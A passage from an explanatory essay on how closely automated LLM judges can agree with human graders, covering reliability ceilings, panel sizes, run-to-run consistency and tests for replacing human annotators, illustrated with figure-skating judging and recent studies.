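Across all 20 couples in the Olympic free dance, the standard deviation of quality was about three times that of one judge's noise, which gave the correlation of 0.91. Among the middle ten couples, it was only about two-thirds that of the noise, which gave 0.30. AI output with the same ratios would have the same correlations, regardless of the scale or how much training the graders had.

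The skating figure of 0.91 is too high to expect from experts in most comparisons of leading models' creative work. The models' outputs tend to be close in quality, the instructions rarely define excellence, and experts may want different things from a story or an image. Skating judges also have a career incentive to score close to the rest of the panel, which probably makes them agree more than independent graders would. A developer who expected 0.91 from a group of novelists would wrongly conclude from their lower agreement that they had graded carelessly.

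The skating figure is too low when a rubric covers facts or when the outputs range from broken to excellent. Unlike skating judges, graders of AI output can also usually stop, reread and check. In gymnastics, judges have to look for up to 22 possible deductions in a vault that takes less than five seconds. Bučar Pajek and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the lower reliability they found on some vaults. A grader with an hour to compare two reports has less reason to miss a mistake.

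The skating figure is about right when a test set mixes weak, average and strong outputs, the rubric covers both clear faults and general quality, and the graders are experienced and work independently. The 0.30 figure is the better guide when a developer has already removed the weak outputs and wants experts to rank the rest.

A developer often won't know in advance which of these situations applies, but a small pilot study would reveal it. If two experts graded the same 50 outputs and the true correlation between their grades was 0.60, the measured correlation would usually fall between about 0.4 and 0.75. That range is wide, but it is narrower than the gap between skating's 0.30 and 0.91, and it comes from the relevant graders and outputs.

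## What a ceiling means for automated judges and panel size

A developer who has measured how closely experts agree may treat that figure as the most an automated judge can achieve. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, arguing that an automated scorer "cannot reasonably be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves".

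One of their results contradicts this. In their experiment, 162 people worked with an AI model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the results, and three people from the researchers' lab independently scored 54 results from each task. For the pictures, the three people's scores correlated with each other at 0.39 on average, while GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three people's scores.

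The argument omits the square-root bound, which allows a judge to correlate with one grader more closely than two graders correlate with each other. An ideal judge would reach this bound because it would track exactly the quality that the graders' scores have in common and add no noise of its own. Where two experts agree on about 71% of comparisons, as in GDPval, an ideal judge would agree with one of them on about 78%. A developer who stopped improving a judge at 71% would therefore leave some avoidable error in it.

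*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* credits Uto (2026) with bringing this limit to automated assessment. Uto argues that a model shouldn't lose credit for failing to predict noise in human ratings.

The limit is higher still against the average of several graders. The last two columns of this table apply the usual formulas to the figures from Morabito and colleagues:

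| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | Ideal judge and that average | GPT-5 and one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

GPT-5 was probably a poor judge of both messages and acronyms, but treating human agreement as the ceiling hid this. Morabito and colleagues attribute its low correlations on these tasks to subjectivity. Subjectivity lowers the limit only from 0.81 to 0.73 for messages and 0.68 for acronyms, whereas GPT-5's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.17 and 0.16. With 54 results per task these figures are imprecise, but even a true correlation of 0.42, about the highest that the message scores plausibly allow, would be far below the limit.

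### Sixteen managers and an automated judge

The difference between human agreement and the real limit is especially large when people barely agree. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu asked 16 practising managers to rate an AI model's answers to ten business problems. One problem was whether to launch an AI companion that lonely users were becoming dependent on. The managers rated each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it respected the task's constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it justified the decision and how easily a company could act on it. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same answers.

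The managers' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.158 on average. An ideal judge's ratings could therefore correlate with a single manager's at no more than 0.40, the square root of 0.158. The average of all 16 managers has a reliability of 0.75, so the limit against that average is 0.87. Claude's ratings correlated with the average at 0.715, which is below this limit but more than four times 0.158, so the correlation between managers is not a ceiling on how well a judge can agree with their average. The same formulas imply a correlation of about 0.33 between Claude and a typical single manager.

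These limits are approximate, partly because the formulas apply to ordinary correlations and the published figures are Spearman correlations, which use only ranks. The managers' ratings were also so high, averaging 4.58 out of 5, that many must have been tied. Each manager's 40 ratings cover only ten answers. Claude's correlation with the managers' average was about 0.9 on two of the four criteria, slightly above the 0.87 limit, but this can easily happen by chance with so few answers.

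Despite the strong correlation, Claude rated the answers much more severely than the managers did. Its ratings averaged 3.53, one point below the managers', and only 57.5% fell within one point of the managers' average. A company could use Claude to rank the answers roughly as this panel would, but if it set a pass mark of 4 on Claude's ratings, it would reject many answers that the managers liked.

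### Comparing a judge with people fairly

Ozturk Birim and colleagues say that Claude matched the managers' collective opinion more consistently than any one manager matched another. That isn't quite true, since one pair of managers correlated at 0.88. The comparison is also uneven, because Claude was compared with the average of 16 managers, while each manager was compared with one other manager.

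In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained experts and two automated judges score AI replies to people in distress. On how far a reply endorsed the person's own view of events, the experts had a kappa of 0.40 with each other, while the judges had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Chi and colleagues caution that these figures don't mean the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

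If the kappas behave like correlations, correcting for the averaging of the experts' ratings lowers the automated judges' agreement with a single expert to about 0.54. That is still above the experts' kappa with each other, 0.40, but the experts' kappa is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. On how soothing the replies were, the experts agreed with each other at 0.80, and both automated judges had lower agreement than that, even with the experts' average.

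An automated judge can seem better or worse than a person depending on whether its scores are compared with one person's or with the average of several people's. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), automated judges' scores for task quality correlated with one person's at 0.418 and with the average of three people's at 0.519. The agreement between people fell between these two figures, although the judges' scores were the same in both cases. *M-GATE* reports that the average of three automated judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.78, compared with 0.71 between two people. But one judge and one person correlated at only about 0.65, and averaging three scores on each side would by itself raise that to about 0.77.

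A fairer comparison tests the managers in the same way as Claude. If each of the 16 managers were compared with the average of the other 15, the typical correlation would be about 0.34, while Claude's would be about 0.71. Claude therefore predicted the group's opinion much better than a typical manager did. This doesn't show whether Claude had better business judgement, because nobody carried out the decisions to see which ones worked.

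*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) expresses this kind of result as rater equivalence, the number of people whose average would match the group's opinion as closely as the judge does. A GPT-5 judge matched the group better than 29 of 36 individual participants did, and was equivalent to about two people. By the same measure, Claude was equivalent to about 11 managers. That estimate is very rough. Even if the 40 ratings were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from three managers to more managers than the panel had.

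### Judges that agree with each other

Automated judges can agree closely with each other and still disagree with experts. For *LitReview Arena* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues asked 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare drafts of literature reviews on topics they knew. People had written some of the drafts and nine AI systems had written the rest, but the experts didn't know which were which. The AI drafts won 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23%.

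Zhao and colleagues then had two language models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, judge drafts on the same criteria. They measured agreement between the two models and compared Qwen's choices with the experts':

| Criterion | Two experts | Two automated judges | Qwen and an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
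| Research suggestions | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

The last column isn't strictly comparable with the others because it gives the judge half credit whenever the expert saw no winner. Even so, a developer who looked only at agreement between the automated judges would be misled about how well they match the experts. The automated judges agreed with each other more than the experts did on three of the five criteria, but Qwen often disagreed with the experts on overall usefulness, the criterion on which the experts agreed most. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models share a bias toward polished writing over well-supported claims and original ideas.

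Much of Qwen's disagreement with the experts concerned the human drafts. The experts ranked these above all nine AI systems for overall usefulness, while Qwen ranked them eighth out of ten. The two published rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.97 without the human drafts and 0.64 with them. (Zhao and colleagues report 0.47 rather than 0.64, perhaps because they used only the 500 comparisons that Qwen judged.) A developer could therefore use Qwen to choose between these AI systems, but its ranking would badly mislead them about whether any of the systems had caught up with human authors.

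Zhao and colleagues improved the judge by showing it experts' decisions about similar drafts, along with research gaps that human authors had identified. Its alignment with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The gain was larger than with randomly chosen examples, and other models improved too. If noise in the experts' choices had caused most of the original disagreement, relevant examples could not have helped so much.

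*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found the same pattern in 2,430 comparisons on community health, where kappa was 0.45 between automated judges but only 0.13 between those judges and people.

Adding more automated judges does little to correct errors they share. The judges in M-GATE correlated with each other at 0.83 and with individual people at about 0.65. Averaging any number of similar judges would raise the correlation with one person to at most 0.71, while an ideal judge would reach 0.84.

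### Consistency from one run to the next

An automated judge can score the same output differently on different runs, much as a person can on different days. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each with the same instructions. Alpha between runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries matched their source articles, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they chose between chatbot conversations on the MT-Bench test. The most consistent model on MT-Bench gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61% of cases.

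Some more recent tests found much better consistency. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), alpha between runs on MT-Bench was above 0.93 for models from several developers. But the most consistent, a small model called Qwen 3 8B with an alpha of 0.99, changed its verdict in 19% of cases on MT-Bench and 37% on a second benchmark, JudgeBench, when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less consistent between runs on MT-Bench, but swapping the answers changed its verdict in only 3.5% of cases on MT-Bench and 2.0% on JudgeBench. A developer who only repeated each comparison in the same order would wrongly conclude that the small model was the better judge.

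Some of the variation between runs comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay grading, found that the chosen temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Removing the randomness doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that accuracy on the summaries fell slightly without it, but rose by one to three percentage points with a majority vote over three runs.

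Averaging several runs of one automated judge raises reliability as the panel formula predicts. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a space-mission problem five times each. A single run had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of all five had a reliability of 0.94. But this average estimates only Gemini's own long-run average score for each solution. In the essay audit, nine of 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run and the other three needed two, yet each judge's scores had their own bias. More runs would have measured that bias more precisely without reducing it.

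### Programs that score skating

Hirosawa and colleagues used official grades of execution to both train and test their program for double Axels. Given the reliability they found for the championship judges, an ideal program could correlate at 0.80 with one judge and at 0.97 with the nine-judge average. But if the whole panel overrates famous skaters, a program that learns to do the same will look more accurate on this test.

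Range restriction lowers the limit for automated judges too. Among the couples who finished fourth to thirteenth in the 2026 Olympic free dance, an ideal automated judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.55 with one judge's totals and 0.88 with the panel's average.

Cameras that measure how far a skater rotated in a jump don't have to be trained on judges' opinions. Engineers can check the measurements against the actual rotation, so disagreement among judges doesn't limit the cameras' accuracy. The quality of a programme can't be measured physically, so the best available test of an automated judge would probably be to compare its scores with control scores from slow video review, by people who hadn't seen the panel's marks.

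### How many graders to use

Rearranging the panel formula gives the number of graders needed for a target reliability:

graders = target × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − target))

Here r is the reliability of one grader. Rounding up gives these panel sizes:

| Target reliability of the average | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
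| 0.95 | 76 | 19 | 3 |

The first column of panel sizes roughly matches the counselling experts who rated complete AI sessions, and the middle column roughly matches the experts in GDPval. The last column resembles skating judges marking a full field, where one judge would usually be enough to separate strong couples from weak ones. Skating still needs nine judges because the medals depend on small differences between the best couples, and because a lone judge's bias would decide the result.

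The number of grades needed rises quickly with the target reliability. If a single grader's reliability is 0.2, grading 200 stories to a panel reliability of 0.80 takes 3,200 separate grades, and a target of 0.90 takes 7,200. A clearer rubric that raised single-grader reliability to 0.5 would reduce those numbers to 800 and 1,800. The developer should check that the rubric still captures what matters, because graders can agree closely on trivial questions.

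Adding graders also can't correct a mistake that most of them make. In the study of emotional support, ordinary people's ratings of endorsement had a single-rater reliability of 0.08, so it would take 46 of them to reach a panel reliability of 0.80. But a majority of the ordinary raters detected only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had identified. A larger panel would measure more precisely what ordinary people notice, but could still miss what the experts saw.

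### When to add items instead

If the purpose is to compare models, the developer usually gains more from new items than from extra grades on the same ones. Suppose the budget covers 400 grades and one grade has a standard deviation of 1.0. The table shows the standard error of a model's average score, meaning the typical distance between the measured average and the true one:

| Reliability of one grader | 100 stories, four graders each | 400 stories, one grader each |
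|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 0.050 |

More stories help in every row, especially when graders are reliable, because a second reliable opinion on the same story adds very little. This assumes that new stories cost nothing extra and that each grader marks a similar share of every model's work, so that differences in severity cancel out. Some stories still need at least two graders, because the developer can't measure reliability without them.

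*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) illustrates the benefit of averaging over items. People and automated judges rated 300 responses from 25 models on traits such as deference and guardedness. For single responses, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged each model's ratings, because differences between prompts and raters partly cancelled out.

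Extra graders are worth the money when the score of one particular item matters, for example when an editor has to pick the best of five stories.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a formal way to decide whether a program can replace human graders. The test removes one person from the panel at a time and checks whether that person or the program agrees more closely with the remaining graders. It compares both with the same graders, so averaging gives the program no unfair advantage. The program passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, with some allowance for its lower cost.

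The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks several human grades for each and replaces one of them with the program's grade. The program passes if the mixed panel's agreement is no more than a set margin below the all-human panel's. About 100 items are often enough.

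Suppose three graders correlate with each other at 0.50. An ideal judge that replaces one of them would correlate with each of the other two at 0.71, raising the average over the three pairs to 0.64. A poor judge that correlates with each person at only 0.30 would lower the average to 0.37 and fail.

Passing is a modest achievement when the graders barely agree. A program as noisy as one of the 16 managers could pass, even though its ratings would correlate at only 0.40 with the managers' shared view of quality. A developer should therefore also report how close the program comes to the square-root limit. Neither result would reveal a bias that the program and all the graders share.

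### When more than one rating is defensible

Both tests become harder to interpret when graders disagree for good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked answers to essay questions from the Thai bar exam. On three of the 15 marks compared, one examiner read the answers differently from the other two and gave much lower scores. Of the automated judges, 22 agreed with the two examiners and only one leaned towards the third. The 22 included small and large models from many companies, but they may have learned the same interpretation from similar training data, so their agreement doesn't show which reading of the law is better.

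A developer in this position could ask the examiners to explain their marks. If one examiner has made a mistake, the developer can correct the mark and test the automated judge against it. If both readings are defensible, averaging the marks could give a result that neither reading supports. It would be more informative to report the marks under each reading and say which one the automated judge follows.

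Graders who agree can also seem to disagree if the form allows only one answer. Two editors might both think a story could reasonably pass or fail on whether its ending feels earned, but one may tick "pass" and the other "fail". Letting graders mark every rating they would accept avoids this. The developer can then count the automated judge as wrong only when it gives a rating that most graders would reject.

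When raters disagree because of stable differences in taste, the developer should report the whole distribution of ratings. An automated judge should predict that distribution, for example that 60% of readers will like a story. A judge that returns the same verdict on every run doesn't do this, so the developer would have to ask it for the percentages and check them against a new group of readers.
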